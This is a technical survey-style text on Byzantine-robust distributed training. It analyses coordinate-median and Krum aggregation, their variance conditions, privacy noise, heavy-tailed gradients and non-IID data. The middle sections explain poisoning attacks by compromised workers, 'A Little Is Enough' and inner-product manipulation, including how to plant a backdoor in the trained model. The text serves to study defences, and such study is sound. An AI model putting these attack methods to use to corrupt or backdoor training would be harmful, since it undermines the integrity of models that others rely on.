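The second step holds because the median minimises the average absolute distance to the values. In the example, the standard deviation is √2 and the gap is 1. The gap can come close to the limit, for example reaching 98% of a standard deviation when 49% of the workers have one value and 51% another.

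Applying the inequality to every coordinate of the honest workers' full gradients shows that their coordinate median lies within a distance G of ∇L_H. So if training with full gradients and no Byzantine workers stops because the median has reached zero, the honest gradient ∇L_H has norm at most G. With identical data, G is about s/√N and vanishes as N grows, but with different data it may not vanish. This error floor is like the G² term in Ruan and colleagues' bound, and *Byzantine-Robust Muon (2026)* has a similar term for robust training with the Muon optimizer.

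The failure of step 4 matters even when the median and the mean agree. In the earlier example with 16 honest workers, half sent x − 1 and half sent x + 1. Their median, taken as the midpoint of the two middle values, is x, which is correct. If one Byzantine worker joins and sends x + 1, nine of the seventeen values are x + 1 and the median jumps to x + 1. A normal distribution prevents such jumps because it places many honest values near the centre, where this example has none.

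### A counterexample for training

In *Distributed Training with Heterogeneous Data*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019) study how the gap between the expected median and the true gradient affects a whole training run. They assume there are no Byzantine workers, but make no assumption about how the workers' data relate to each other. They prove that the average squared gradient norm over a run is at most a term that shrinks as the number of rounds grows, plus a term that depends on the gap and shrinks only if the gap does.

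To show that the need for identical data is not a weakness of the proof, they construct a problem with one parameter x and three workers. Worker i has the loss ½(x − aᵢ)², with a₁ = 0, a₂ = 1 and a₃ = 5. The gradients are x, x − 1 and x − 5, so the median is always x − 1. Training ends at x = 1, where the gradient of the average loss is −1, but the minimum of the average loss is at x = 2.

If the third worker's optimum were 500 instead of 5, the median would follow the same path, while the true minimum would move to 167. Ignoring distant values protects the server if the third worker is Byzantine, but it also means disregarding an honest worker's data.

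Chen and colleagues remark that earlier researchers, including Yin and colleagues, had more or less noticed this possibility and avoided it by assuming identical data. Yin and colleagues' experiments split handwritten digits among the workers at random, so they do not test what happens when the workers' data distributions differ.

The same problem affects signSGD, in which each worker saves communication by sending only the sign of each gradient entry, and the server takes a majority vote. Chen and colleagues show that, for an odd number of workers, the majority sign is the sign of the median. In the three-worker example, signSGD therefore also ends at x = 1.

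### Adding noise to move the median towards the mean

As a remedy, Chen and colleagues have each worker add random noise to its gradient. The noise must come from a symmetric distribution with a single peak, such as a normal distribution. They prove that as the noise's standard deviation b grows, the expected median approaches the mean, and the gap between them shrinks at least as fast as 1/b.

This works for the same reason that small N helped in the example above. Wide noise blurs the clusters at 0 and 3 into one broad peak centred near 1, whose median is close to its mean.

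The noise also makes the median fluctuate, with a variance proportional to b², so training needs smaller steps and more rounds. The 2020 conference version of *Distributed Training with Heterogeneous Data* balances these effects by increasing b slowly with the planned number of rounds T. The average squared gradient norm then falls as 1/T^(1/3), compared with 1/√T for ordinary stochastic gradient descent. A tenfold reduction takes 1,000 times as many rounds instead of 100.

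A further cost is robustness. Byzantine workers do the most damage to a median by all sending extreme values on one side, which moves it a fixed number of places along the sorted honest values. Noise spreads those values out, so each place covers a greater distance. Chen and colleagues describe this trade-off but leave its size to future work. For the example with two thirds of the honest workers at 0 and one third at 3, a large number of workers and normal noise, it can be calculated:

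| Noise b | Median, no Byzantine workers | Range that 10% Byzantine workers can reach | Largest error (true mean is 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.42 to 0.93 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.56 to 1.27 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.26 to 1.71 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 1.00 | −0.41 to 2.41 | 1.41 |

A moderate amount of noise more than halves the largest error. With b = 10, the median has almost no error without attackers, but attackers who control 10% of the workers can reverse its sign. The best amount of noise depends on δ and the spread of the workers' means, which are not available to the server.

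Chen and colleagues' experiments support the remedy only indirectly, because they tested signSGD, not the median. They used handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, and gave each worker some data from one or two of the ten classes that no other worker had. On the digits, signSGD without noise got stuck at a large gradient and reached poor accuracy. Adding noise, or computing gradients on mini-batches, reduced the gradient. But in the 2019 version they note that the added noise was too weak to close the gap between median and mean, and suggest that random exploration may explain part of the improvement.

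The remedy also has less to correct in over-parameterised models, where the gap is usually small near the minimum, as Chen and colleagues point out.

Another response is to assume a single distribution only within each group of workers. *Byzantine-Robust Clustered Federated Learning (2023)* divides the workers into such clusters, takes the coordinate median within each one, and imposes Yin and colleagues' variance and skewness conditions on each cluster separately. The limit on δ then has to allow for all the Byzantine workers attacking the smallest cluster together. If that cluster has 10 of 100 workers, five Byzantine workers are enough to make up half of it.

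## Whether the variance condition holds when workers share one distribution

A shared distribution is the easiest case for both rules, because honest gradients then differ only by sampling noise. Krum's theorem still requires the ratio σ/‖g‖ to stay below 1/η, which is about 10% with 20 workers, 4 of them Byzantine. The ratio measured on a small image classifier was far above this limit, and two well-known attacks exploit this.

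### Measured variance-to-norm ratios

El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Guirguis (2019), in *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers*, estimated the ratio over the first 100 training steps for several batch sizes up to 256. They compared it with the limits of Multi-Krum and of minimum-diameter averaging, which averages the n − f received vectors whose largest pairwise distance is smallest. Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD*, give the limit of minimum-diameter averaging as (n − f)/(√8 · f), the loosest among the rules they discuss.

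For n = 18, the formulas give these limits on σ/‖g‖:

| Rule | Limit, f = 1 | Limit, f = 5 | Batch sizes that met the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 0.16 | 0.08 | none up to 256 |
| Minimum-diameter averaging | 6.0 | 0.92 | 32 and 128 for f = 1; none up to 256 for f = 5 |

El Mhamdi and colleagues also quote 0.08 for Multi-Krum with f = 5. This agrees with 1/η, so the "variance" in their ratio is a standard deviation.

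The measured ratios appear only in a plot, but the table gives a lower bound. A batch of 256 did not meet the limit of minimum-diameter averaging with f = 5, so the ratio at that batch size was above roughly 0.9, or eleven times Multi-Krum's limit. Because noise falls with the square root of the batch size, Multi-Krum would have needed a batch at least 120 times larger, about 31,000 examples per worker per step. The 13 honest workers would together have processed about 400,000 images per step, eight times the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, one of the study's two image sets.

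The measurement probably makes the condition look easier to meet than it is, because gradients are usually longest at the start of training and the noise does not shrink as the gradients do. But it comes from one small set-up, which El Mhamdi and colleagues themselves call academic, and the ratio could differ for other models.

### A shift that hides inside the honest spread

A violated condition removes the guarantee but does not show that an attacker can do harm. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, supplied an attack that does. Earlier attackers had sent vectors far from the honest ones, which robust rules reject. Baruch and colleagues instead have all Byzantine workers send the honest mean plus a small multiple z of the honest standard deviation in each coordinate:

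mean of coordinate j + z · σⱼ

If 24 of 50 workers are Byzantine, they need 26 values at or beyond their own to control the coordinate median, so two honest workers must happen to lie further out than they do. Baruch and colleagues calculate the shift that 2 workers in 50 exceed by chance, and get z = 1.75 standard deviations. But only the 26 honest workers can exceed it, and two of them do so on average when z is about 1.4. Fewer attackers can shift the median much less. If 10 of the 50 workers are Byzantine, they need 16 of the 40 honest workers beyond them, and z drops to about 0.25.

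Attackers can get a larger shift past Krum. Two honest vectors are at an expected squared distance of 2σ² from each other. The attackers' vector is at an expected squared distance of (1 + z²)σ² from an honest one, which is smaller when z is below 1. For n = 20 and f = 4, Krum scores each vector by summing the squared distances to its 14 nearest neighbours. An attacker has three identical copies at distance zero and eleven honest neighbours, so its score is 11(1 + z²)σ². When z is at least 1, an honest vector scores 14 · 2σ² = 28σ². If the model has many parameters, so that distances stay close to their expected values, Krum returns the attackers' vector whenever z is below about 1.24.

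At z = 1, this vector and a typical honest vector are both at a distance of σ from the true gradient. Over many rounds, honest errors largely cancel out because they point in a new direction each time, but the attackers can push in the same direction every round, so their errors add up.

The shift has length zσ, so how much it matters depends on the variance-to-norm ratio. If Krum's condition holds for 20 workers and 4 attackers, a shift of 1.24σ is at most 13% of the gradient's length. At a ratio of 0.9, the same shift is longer than the gradient.

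Baruch and colleagues report that corrupting 20% of workers was enough to cut the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 model by 50%. Attackers could also use shifts within the same range to plant a backdoor, which makes the model give a chosen answer to chosen inputs, without hurting its accuracy on the rest. The defences rely on the assumption that all workers draw from one distribution, but this also helps the attackers, who can estimate the honest mean and standard deviation from their own data without seeing anyone else's gradients.

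El Mhamdi and colleagues ran this attack against minimum-diameter averaging with 20 workers. Accuracy fell from 67% without an attack to around 40% with 8 Byzantine workers. The damage became clear only when more than 20% of the workers were Byzantine, and larger batches reduced it. El Mhamdi and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to the unmet variance condition. This explanation fits the rule's limit on the ratio, which is 1.4 with 4 Byzantine workers but only 0.53 with 8, well below the measured ratio. The results do not establish it, however, because more attackers and noisier gradients would help the attack even if the true threshold were different.

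A NeurIPS reviewer of *A Little Is Enough* (2019), playing devil's advocate, asked whether it was a tautology that defences fail outside their working hypothesis. In one sense it is, since the attack contradicts none of the theorems. Baruch and colleagues acknowledge in the conference version that an attacker can exploit the variance between workers if it is high enough. The reviewer also wanted a more thorough analysis of what was wrong with the hypothesis, and the measured ratios provide part of one.

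### Reversing the median when the gradient is weak

In inner-product manipulation, the other attack, Byzantine workers try to make the inner product of the server's output and the true gradient negative, so that the step raises the loss. Xie and colleagues did this to Krum with small reversed gradients. Large ones work better against the coordinate median.

Suppose three honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with mean 0.1, and two Byzantine workers send −4 and −2. The median is −0.1, which has the opposite sign to the honest mean. With nearly half the workers Byzantine, the attackers can push the median to the end of the range of honest values, but not outside it.

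Xie and colleagues prove that, in general, attackers can make the coordinate median point the wrong way when n = 2f + 1 and the gradient is small. In each coordinate, the attackers place all their values beyond the honest ones, on the side opposite the gradient's sign, so the median is the most extreme honest value on that side. By a classical bound on extreme values, this value is on average at least σⱼ/√(n − f − 1) away from the mean. If the gradient is smaller than this bound in every coordinate, the expected output points the wrong way.

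The bound holds for any noise distribution. For normal noise the extreme value lies much further out, and the shift can also be calculated for smaller numbers of attackers. The table below shows this calculation for 25 workers, assuming the noise-to-gradient ratio is the same in every coordinate. Its last column is the limit 1/√(n − f) from the median's variance-to-norm condition.

| Byzantine workers, of 25 | Average shift of the median | Ratio σ/‖g‖ at which its sign flips | Limit in the proof |
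|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 σⱼ | 19 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.31 σⱼ | 3.2 | 0.22 |
| 8 | 0.62 σⱼ | 1.6 | 0.24 |
| 12 | 1.67 σⱼ | 0.60 | 0.28 |

The proof's bound is much stricter than necessary when attackers are few, and within a factor of about two of the actual limit when they are almost half of the workers. At a ratio near 1, the median would keep its direction against 8 attackers but lose it against 12. In a real network the ratio varies between coordinates, and those with weak gradients flip first.

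Xie and colleagues tested the worst case in the table, with 12 of 25 workers Byzantine, in the same CIFAR-10 set-up they used for Krum. Each Byzantine worker sent −ε times the average honest gradient. The median failed for ε = 10 and ε = 0.1. With ε = 0, the attackers sent zeros and training stopped making progress, because twelve zeros make the median zero in every coordinate where the thirteen honest workers do not all agree on the sign. The median withstood the attack with ε = −10, which exaggerates the correct direction.

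Yin and colleagues had tested the median successfully against workers that trained on wrong labels. Xie and colleagues suggest that the values such workers produce fall on both sides of the honest ones and largely offset each other.

### Larger batches and worker momentum

Both attacks weaken when the honest gradients move closer together. Larger batches achieve this at the cost of more computation in every round, while momentum obtains a similar reduction from gradients that the worker has already computed. Instead of its latest gradient Vₜ, each worker sends

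mₜ = β · mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β) · Vₜ

where β is a number between 0 and 1. A gradient that is k rounds old has weight (1 − β)βᵏ in this sum, so mₜ is a weighted average over roughly the last 1/(1 − β) gradients. If the sampling errors of different rounds are independent, their variances add with squared weights, and the noise variance of mₜ settles at

σ² · (1 − β)/(1 + β)

With β = 0.9, the average covers about 10 gradients, but the variance falls by a factor of 19 because older gradients still contribute a little. With β = 0.99, it falls by a factor of 199. A ratio of 0.9 would then drop to about 0.21 with β = 0.9 and 0.06 with β = 0.99. Only 0.06 is below the 0.08 that Multi-Krum needs with 18 workers and 5 attackers.

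This calculation assumes that the true gradient stays the same while the average builds up. In practice the parameters move, so mₜ includes gradients from earlier parameter values. If those gradients point in different directions, the average is shorter than the current gradient, and part of the gain in the ratio disappears. Small steps limit this effect. Any fixed β also leaves some noise in mₜ, so the condition still fails close enough to a minimum where the gradient noise persists.

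With Krum or the median, the workers have to apply the momentum themselves, whereas with plain averaging it makes no difference whether the workers or the server do it. If the server applies momentum after the aggregation rule, the rule still receives raw gradients with their full spread, and an attacker can still submit a malicious gradient that falls within that spread. A constant push in one direction then passes through the server's running average unchanged.

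El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2021), in *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent*, tested worker momentum in 736 training configurations with two attacks and six defences, running each five times. Where an attack had lowered the best accuracy by at least 20%, worker momentum always raised it, and in more than 60% of these cases it recovered at least 20%. The recovery was smaller in the rest, so momentum did not always neutralise the attack.

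*Byzantine-Robust Muon* still uses this technique. The server applies a robust rule to the workers' momenta, and the proof rewrites each honest worker's momentum as a weighted average of past gradients. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (2026) applies momentum twice. Its proof still assumes that the noise of a single gradient has bounded variance, because averaging over rounds can reduce a variance only if it is finite.

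### Privacy noise

Differential privacy makes the gradients noisier on purpose. Each worker limits each example's gradient to a maximum length C, then adds normal noise to the batch average before sending it.

Guerraoui and colleagues, in the first of their two papers on the subject, add this noise to the variance-to-norm condition. A privacy guarantee has two parameters: ε, where smaller means more private, and a small failure probability p. The required noise has standard deviation

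s = 2C · √(2 ln(1.25/p)) / (bε)

in every coordinate, where b is the batch size. Over d parameters its variance adds up to ds², and the condition becomes

√(σ² + ds²) ≤ ‖g‖/η

The noise grows with √d, but the gradient's length cannot exceed C however many parameters the model has. Even if sampling noise is zero and the gradient has its maximum length, the condition requires

b ≥ η · √(8d · ln(1.25/p)) / ε

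The ResNet-50 image model has 25.6 million parameters. With p = 10⁻⁶, ε close to 1, 20 workers and 4 attackers, Krum would need more than 500,000 examples per worker in each round. Guerraoui and colleagues calculate that even minimum-diameter averaging, which has a looser limit, would need more than 5,000 for this model. If the batch size is fixed, the remaining option is to tolerate fewer attackers, and under minimum-diameter averaging the Byzantine fraction has to shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√d.

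With any feasible batch size, large models therefore cannot meet the condition at any point in training, not only near a minimum. Guerraoui and colleagues describe the conflict as hard to resolve in practice, but not strictly impossible.

They also consider a rule that satisfies (α, f)-resilience in every round despite the privacy noise. For strongly convex losses, its error after T rounds is proportional to d · ln(1/p)/(Tb²ε²). Without privacy, the error is proportional to 1/T and does not depend on d. To show that the factor d can occur, they use a rule that returns one honest worker's gradient per round. Averaging many honest gradients would reduce the noise, so the result is most relevant to rules such as Krum, which keep only one vector.

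Their experiment used minimum-diameter averaging to train a deliberately small model, a 69-parameter classifier that detects phishing websites, on 11 workers, 5 of them Byzantine. A batch size of 10 was enough when there was neither privacy noise nor an attack, but the noise hampered training even without an attack. At a batch size of 50, training withstood either the attacks or the noise alone, but the two together noticeably weakened the protection. At 500, it withstood both together. Handling both therefore required about fifty times as many examples per round as training with neither, even for a model far smaller than typical neural networks.

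### Noise with infinite variance

The condition also requires σ to be finite. If the noise is heavy-tailed, meaning that rare gradients are enormous, its variance may be infinite, and σ/‖g‖ is then infinite throughout training. Tao, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning under Heterogeneity and Heavy Tails* that such noise is common in federated learning, where workers train together on data that stay with their owners, and especially when the data differ between workers.

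Some analyses replace the variance bound with a weaker one, which requires the average of ‖Vᵢ − ∇Lᵢ‖ʰ to be finite for some h between 1 and 2. The case h = 2 is the usual assumption, and smaller values allow heavier tails. If the variance is infinite, a larger batch doesn't make it finite. The typical error still shrinks, but more slowly. If h = 1.5, it falls in proportion to the inverse cube root of the batch size, so reducing it tenfold takes 1,000 times as many examples, compared with 100 times when the variance is finite.

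A worker's gradient variance is always finite if its dataset and gradients are finite, so infinite variance is an idealisation of data in which a few extreme examples dominate the variance. A variance estimate from a hundred training steps may include none of these examples.

Tao and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with three robust rules, each preceded by a step that averages every vector with its nearest neighbours. Accuracy under light-tailed and heavy-tailed noise was 56.5% and 46.9% for Krum, 48.2% and 40.3% for the trimmed mean, and 46.4% and 39.1% for the geometric median. They designed the study for workers with different data, so these accuracies are weak evidence about the identical-data case. A rule that discards outliers also protects against an honest worker's occasional huge gradient. They found that ordinary momentum training with plain averaging suffered sudden collapses even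 with no Byzantine workers, and that robust aggregation reduced these collapses.

Their remedy is clipping, which shortens any gradient or momentum vector above a set length, combined with steps of normalised length. The clipped vectors have finite variance, at the price of a bias, because clipping distorts the large honest gradients too. Tao and colleagues prove that with high probability the average gradient norm then falls with the number of rounds T like

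T^(−(h − 1)/(3h − 2))

up to logarithms and an error floor proportional to the heterogeneity, which vanishes for identical data. For h = 2 this is T^(−1/4), so a tenfold reduction in the gradient norm takes 10,000 times as many rounds. For h = 1.5 it is T^(−1/5), and the same reduction takes 100,000 times as many.

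## What non-IID data do to honest gradients, with no attacker present

Larger batches and worker momentum reduce sampling noise but not the differences between workers' datasets, which can make Krum and the coordinate median fail even when every worker is honest.

### Sampling noise shrinks, heterogeneity does not

A small example makes both parts of the spread easy to calculate. Ten workers train a classifier to recognise handwritten digits. For each image, the classifier computes a score for each of the ten digits from the pixels and adds a bias, a number that makes the digit more or less likely whatever the image shows. The softmax function turns the ten scores into probabilities. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct digit, and for a single image the gradient of digit c's bias is

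p_c − 1 if the image shows digit c, and p_c if it does not

where p_c is the probability that the classifier gives to digit c. An untrained classifier with all parameters at zero gives every digit a probability of 0.1. Each image then contributes −0.9 to the bias of its own digit and +0.1 to the other nine.

If every worker has an even mix of digits, each worker's full gradient is zero in all ten biases, so G² = 0. A worker that uses one image per batch sends a vector with one entry of −0.9 and nine entries of 0.1. Its squared length, 0.81 + 9 · 0.01 = 0.9, is the sampling noise σ².

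If each worker has images of only one digit, all of a worker's images give the same ten values, so σ² = 0. The workers' full gradients now differ, and each lies at a squared distance of 0.9 from their average, which is zero. The spread is as large as before, but it now comes entirely from heterogeneity between workers.

| What each worker sends | Mixed digits, σ² + G² | One digit per worker, σ² + G² |
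|---|---|---|
| Gradient of 1 image | 0.9 + 0 | 0 + 0.9 |
| Gradient of 32 images | 0.028 + 0 | 0 + 0.9 |
| Momentum (β = 0.9) of 32-image gradients | 0.0015 + 0 | 0 + 0.9 |

The last row again assumes that the parameters hardly move while the momentum builds up, so each worker's offset stays the same from round to round.

Karimireddy and colleagues note that robust rules also lose accuracy on identically distributed data when each batch contains a single example, but that a larger batch easily fixes this.

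Ruan and colleagues bound the two parts separately. They assume that each worker's mini-batch gradient equals, on average, the gradient of that worker's own loss, that its variance is bounded, and that the errors of different workers are independent. These noise assumptions are as easy to satisfy when the data are split by class as when they are split at random, and they put no limit on G².

### How experiments create non-IID data

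Benchmark datasets usually come as a single collection, so researchers have to divide them among simulated workers. How they divide the data determines how large G² is.

Sorting by label gives the most extreme split. Karimireddy and colleagues sort the training set by class, cut it into as many equal chunks as there are honest workers, give each worker one chunk, and shuffle the examples within it. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) uses the same split with 20 honest workers on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size, so each worker holds half of one class.

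**Dirichlet splits** use the Dirichlet distribution, which randomly divides a whole into shares. A single parameter, usually written α, controls how uneven the shares are and is unrelated to the angle in Krum's theorem. In one version, each worker draws its own mix of classes. In another, the researcher divides each class among the workers. The second version gives nearly the same mixes when there are many workers, but it also leaves them with unequal amounts of data. With 20 workers and α = 0.5, the standard deviation of their dataset sizes is about 40% of the average size.

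With ten classes, a given class makes up 10% of a worker's data on average, and the variance of this share is 0.09/(10α + 1), which grows as α shrinks. In the digit example, a worker's bias gradients are the predicted probabilities minus its class shares, so G² for the ten biases is the sum of the ten variances, 0.9/(10α + 1).

| α | Chance that two images from one worker show the same class | Median share of a given class on a worker | G² for the ten biases |
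|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 9.7% | 0.009 |
| 1 | 18% | 7.4% | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 5.2% | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 55% | 0.1% | 0.45 |
| One class per worker | 100% | 0% | 0.9 |

There is no agreed value of α at which data count as non-IID. *Secure and Private Federated Learning* (2025) treats α = 10 as IID and α = 0.5 as non-IID. *SpectralKrum* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) uses α = 0.1, where a worker may see only some of the classes. G² can therefore differ several-fold between two papers that both report results on "non-IID CIFAR-10".

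**Long-tailed classes** add imbalance to the dataset as a whole. Karimireddy and colleagues keep a fraction γⁱ of class i, so each class is γ times the size of the one before. With γ = 0.5, the largest of ten classes is 2⁹ = 512 times the size of the smallest. They subsample the test set in the same way, so their accuracies are also measured on imbalanced data.

In real federated learning, a worker's data depend on their source. Tripathi and colleagues give the examples of a phone, whose data reflect its owner's use of apps, and a hospital, whose scans reflect the patients in its region. Such workers can differ in ways that an artificial split by class does not reproduce, such as feature skew, where the same class looks different on different workers. *ProDiGy* (2025) tests feature skew with FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters grouped by writer, and describes FEMNIST's local datasets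 as much more balanced in size than those of a strongly non-IID CIFAR-10 split.

Real workers can also hold very different amounts of data. Federated averaging weights workers by sample size, while plain Krum and the plain median count each worker once. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* examines the effect of weighting these robust rules by sample size to preserve their accuracy. The breakdown point then depends on the share of the data that attackers hold rather than the number of workers they control. For example, if one hospital holds 60% of the data, the weighted median is always that hospital's value.

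According to the same study, most tests of robust rules use 20 to 100 simulated workers and Dirichlet splits of datasets such as MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10. These splits let researchers change G² while keeping everything else fixed. The test results carry over to a real network of hospitals only to the extent that the hospitals differ mainly in class mix.

### One digit per worker

In the digit example with one class per worker, the server receives ten values for each bias, nine of +0.1 and one of −0.9. Their mean is zero, which is correct because all digits are equally common and no bias needs to change.

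The coordinate median is +0.1 for every digit, so the server lowers all ten biases by the same amount. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so this error in the biases has no effect on the classifier. But the same error occurs in the weights that link pixels to digits, where it prevents learning.

Take a pixel in the middle of the image, where a 0 has its hole. Suppose that its average brightness is 0 in images of 0 and, for simplicity, 0.5 in images of every other digit. The gradient of a weight is the gradient of the corresponding bias multiplied by the brightness of the pixel. The ten workers therefore send the following values:

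- For the weight that links this pixel to the digit 0, the worker with zeros sends 0 and the other nine send 0.05. The mean is 0.045.
- For the weight that links it to the digit 3, the worker with threes sends −0.45, the worker with zeros sends 0 and the other eight send 0.05. The mean is −0.005, and it is the same for every other digit except 0.

With averaging, the server lowers the weight for 0 and slightly raises the other nine, so a bright centre becomes evidence against a 0. With the median, the gradient is 0.05 for all ten weights, so the server lowers them all equally and the classifier learns nothing from this pixel. The only worker with any threes sent a large value for the digit 3, but the median treats it as an outlier.

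In real images the brightness varies more from digit to digit, and the medians for different digits differ slightly, so a little of the correct signal can survive. Taking the median instead of the mean still removes almost everything that distinguishes one class from another. Chen and colleagues showed that the gap between the median and the mean can prevent convergence.

Krum returns one worker's gradient, so each step fits a single digit. If we look only at the biases, any two workers' gradients differ by 1 in two coordinates, so the squared distance between them is 2. If the server assumes no attackers, Krum sums the squared distances from each worker to its eight nearest neighbours, and every worker scores 16. Krum breaks the tie by choosing the worker with the lowest index, which holds the examples of the digit 0, and the server raises the bias for 0 and lowers the rest.

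The tie also persists from round to round if the server trains only the biases. Each worker's gradient is the classifier's current probabilities with 1 subtracted from the entry for that worker's digit, so the distances between gradients never change. Krum returns the first worker's gradient every time, and the classifier becomes increasingly certain that every image is a 0. When it gives 0 a probability of 0.9 and splits the rest evenly, the average loss over all ten workers is 4.06, compared with 2.30 before training. In the full classifier, the pixel weights break the tie, but each step still fits only the selected worker's digit.

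Using one worker's gradient per round would work if the server picked the worker at random, because the expected step would equal the average gradient and the extra variance would behave like mini-batch noise. Krum does not choose at random and can favour the same workers in every round, in which case its errors add up. Karimireddy and colleagues conclude that a rule must select honest workers and select each of them about equally often.

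### Two groups and no representative worker

Karimireddy and colleagues use an even simpler example, with an odd number of workers whose values alternate between −1 and +1 from one worker to the next. With 21 workers, eleven hold −1 and ten hold +1, so the mean is −1/21, or about −0.05.

The coordinate median and the geometric median are both −1, the value of the larger group. Krum also returns −1. With no assumed attackers, it scores each worker by the sum of squared distances to its 19 nearest neighbours and picks the lowest score. A worker that holds −1 has ten identical neighbours and nine at a squared distance of 4, so it scores 36. A worker that holds +1 has nine identical neighbours and ten at that distance, so it scores 40.

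All three outputs are about twenty times the size of the true mean, and each would change sign if a single worker switched from −1 to +1. Every worker's value here is far from the true mean, so a rule that selects a typical value cannot come close to that mean.

### The MNIST test with long-tailed classes

To test this, Karimireddy and colleagues trained a small convolutional neural network on a long-tailed version of MNIST, sorted by label. The number of workers is 20 in the main text and 24 in the appendix. None were Byzantine, and each used batches of 32 images. Training ran for 4,500 rounds without momentum. The table gives average test accuracies over three runs.

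| Rule | Identical data | Non-IID data |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 98.79% | 98.75% |
| Krum | 97.95% | 89.90% |
| Coordinate median | 97.72% | 80.36% |
| Geometric median | 98.62% | 82.60% |

The averages show that the non-IID task was no harder in itself, so the losses of 8 to 17 points come from the aggregation rules. These losses are worse than they look because the test set is also long-tailed.

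The largest class in this experiment is about 500 times the size of the smallest, and each digit is about half as common as the one before. The most common digit makes up about 50% of the test images, the top two 75%, the top three 87% and the top four 94%. A network that recognises only the three most common digits, and does so perfectly, would score about 87% here but only about 30% on a test set with equal numbers of each digit. Karimireddy and colleagues interpret the results as showing that the networks learned only the top two or three classes. Krum's average accuracy is slightly above 87%, but its standard deviation across runs is almost five percentage points.

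The rare digits disappear because of how the data are split. With 20 workers, about ten have only the most common digit and about five have only the second most common. Two or three have the third most common, and the last two or three share the remaining seven digits.

The bias formula also applies to the last layer of a neural network with a softmax output. At the start of training, the median is positive for every digit that fewer than half of the workers hold, so the server lowers the biases of those digits. Only the most common digit, which about half the workers hold, avoids this. Krum also favours this digit at first. With 18 neighbours and distances computed from the biases alone, a worker with the most common digit has nine identical neighbours and a score of 18, while a worker with the second most common digit has four and a score of 28.

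The trained networks did better than this simple analysis, which ignores the images and would allow only one digit to be learned. The digits still drop out in the order it predicts.

Not all robust rules fail this way. Centred clipping, which shortens vectors that lie far from a running estimate of the average, reached 98.78% accuracy on the same non-IID data. It uses part of every worker's vector, but it requires choosing a clipping radius. Krum and the two medians recover some of their lost accuracy if the server first averages the workers' vectors in random pairs, a method called bucketing.

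### Newer measurements, including larger models

MNIST is an easy task and splitting the data by class is extreme, so these losses may differ in size in other settings. Two later studies tested robust rules without attackers on harder image tasks with milder or more natural splits.

Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury (2026), in *PoCQ*, trained a network with 1.66 million parameters on PathMNIST, a set of colon tissue images in nine classes. They compared identical data with a Dirichlet split at α = 0.5, using 20 workers. Benjamin, Asokan and colleagues, in *FedSECA* (2024), used three larger networks:

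- They trained ResNet-18, with 11 million parameters, from scratch on CIFAR-10. Five workers had a Dirichlet split with α = 1.
- They fine-tuned DeiT-S, a vision transformer with about 22 million parameters, on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images. Seven workers each had the images from a different group of countries.
- They fine-tuned ConvNeXt-nano on FedISIC, a set of skin lesion images in eight classes. The six workers correspond to the hospitals and devices that the images came from.

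The table gives accuracy in per cent for PathMNIST and the F1 score multiplied by 100 for the other three datasets. The F1 score combines precision and recall and suits classes of unequal size.

| Data | Split | Average | Krum | Trimmed mean | Coordinate median | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | Identical | 78.8 | 69.5 | 78.9 | 78.5 | not tested |
| PathMNIST | Dirichlet, α = 0.5 | 77.6 | 45.5 | 76.9 | 76.2 | not tested |
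| CIFAR-10 | Dirichlet, α = 1 | 88 | 76 | 89 | not tested | 88 |
| EuroSAT | By region | 98 | 54 | 97 | not tested | 97 |
| FedISIC | By hospital | 77 | 22 | 72 | not tested | 67 |

Krum also fails here, and by more than on MNIST. On PathMNIST it was 9 points behind averaging with IID data and 32 points behind with the Dirichlet split. The 9 points come from discarding 19 of 20 updates. Most of the other 23 must come from differences between workers, and Abed and colleagues give the same explanation, that Krum relies on one worker and no single worker has representative data. Pretrained networks did not prevent the failure, since the two largest gaps, on EuroSAT and FedISIC, both occurred during fine-tuning.

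The small number of workers in the *FedSECA* tests may have contributed to Krum's losses. The runs with attackers had two Byzantine workers, which means Krum needs at least seven workers. Only the EuroSAT experiment had that many. If the server kept f = 2 in the runs without attackers, Krum scored each CIFAR-10 worker by its distance to a single neighbour. But EuroSAT had enough workers and still showed a gap of 44 points.

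The evidence on the coordinate median is more mixed. The median lost only 1.4 points on PathMNIST with α = 0.5, compared with 18 points on the sorted, long-tailed MNIST data. The digit example suggests why the PathMNIST loss was small. With α = 0.5 and many workers, a typical worker has some images of most classes, and the median of the bias gradients is about 0.05 instead of 0.1. Over the ten biases, the median's squared error relative to the average is about 0.02, compared with 0.15 for a typical worker's gradient. The PathMNIST result also depends on how errors build up over training.

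Benjamin and colleagues did not test the median. The closest rules they tested, the trimmed mean and the geometric median, both stayed within a point of averaging on CIFAR-10 and EuroSAT, but lost 5 and 10 points on the hospital data. They argue that rules which look for a central value perform poorly on very heterogeneous data, even without Byzantine workers, because these rules treat a large deviation as a sign of malice. Their results strongly support this for Krum, but support it for the other two rules only on the hospital data.

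In both studies, workers trained on their own data for one or more full passes (five per round in Abed and colleagues' study) before the server combined the results. Each worker's model fits its own data more closely with this training, so the updates can differ by more than the gradients at a shared starting point. The measured losses therefore reflect both local training and G², and neither study separates the two.

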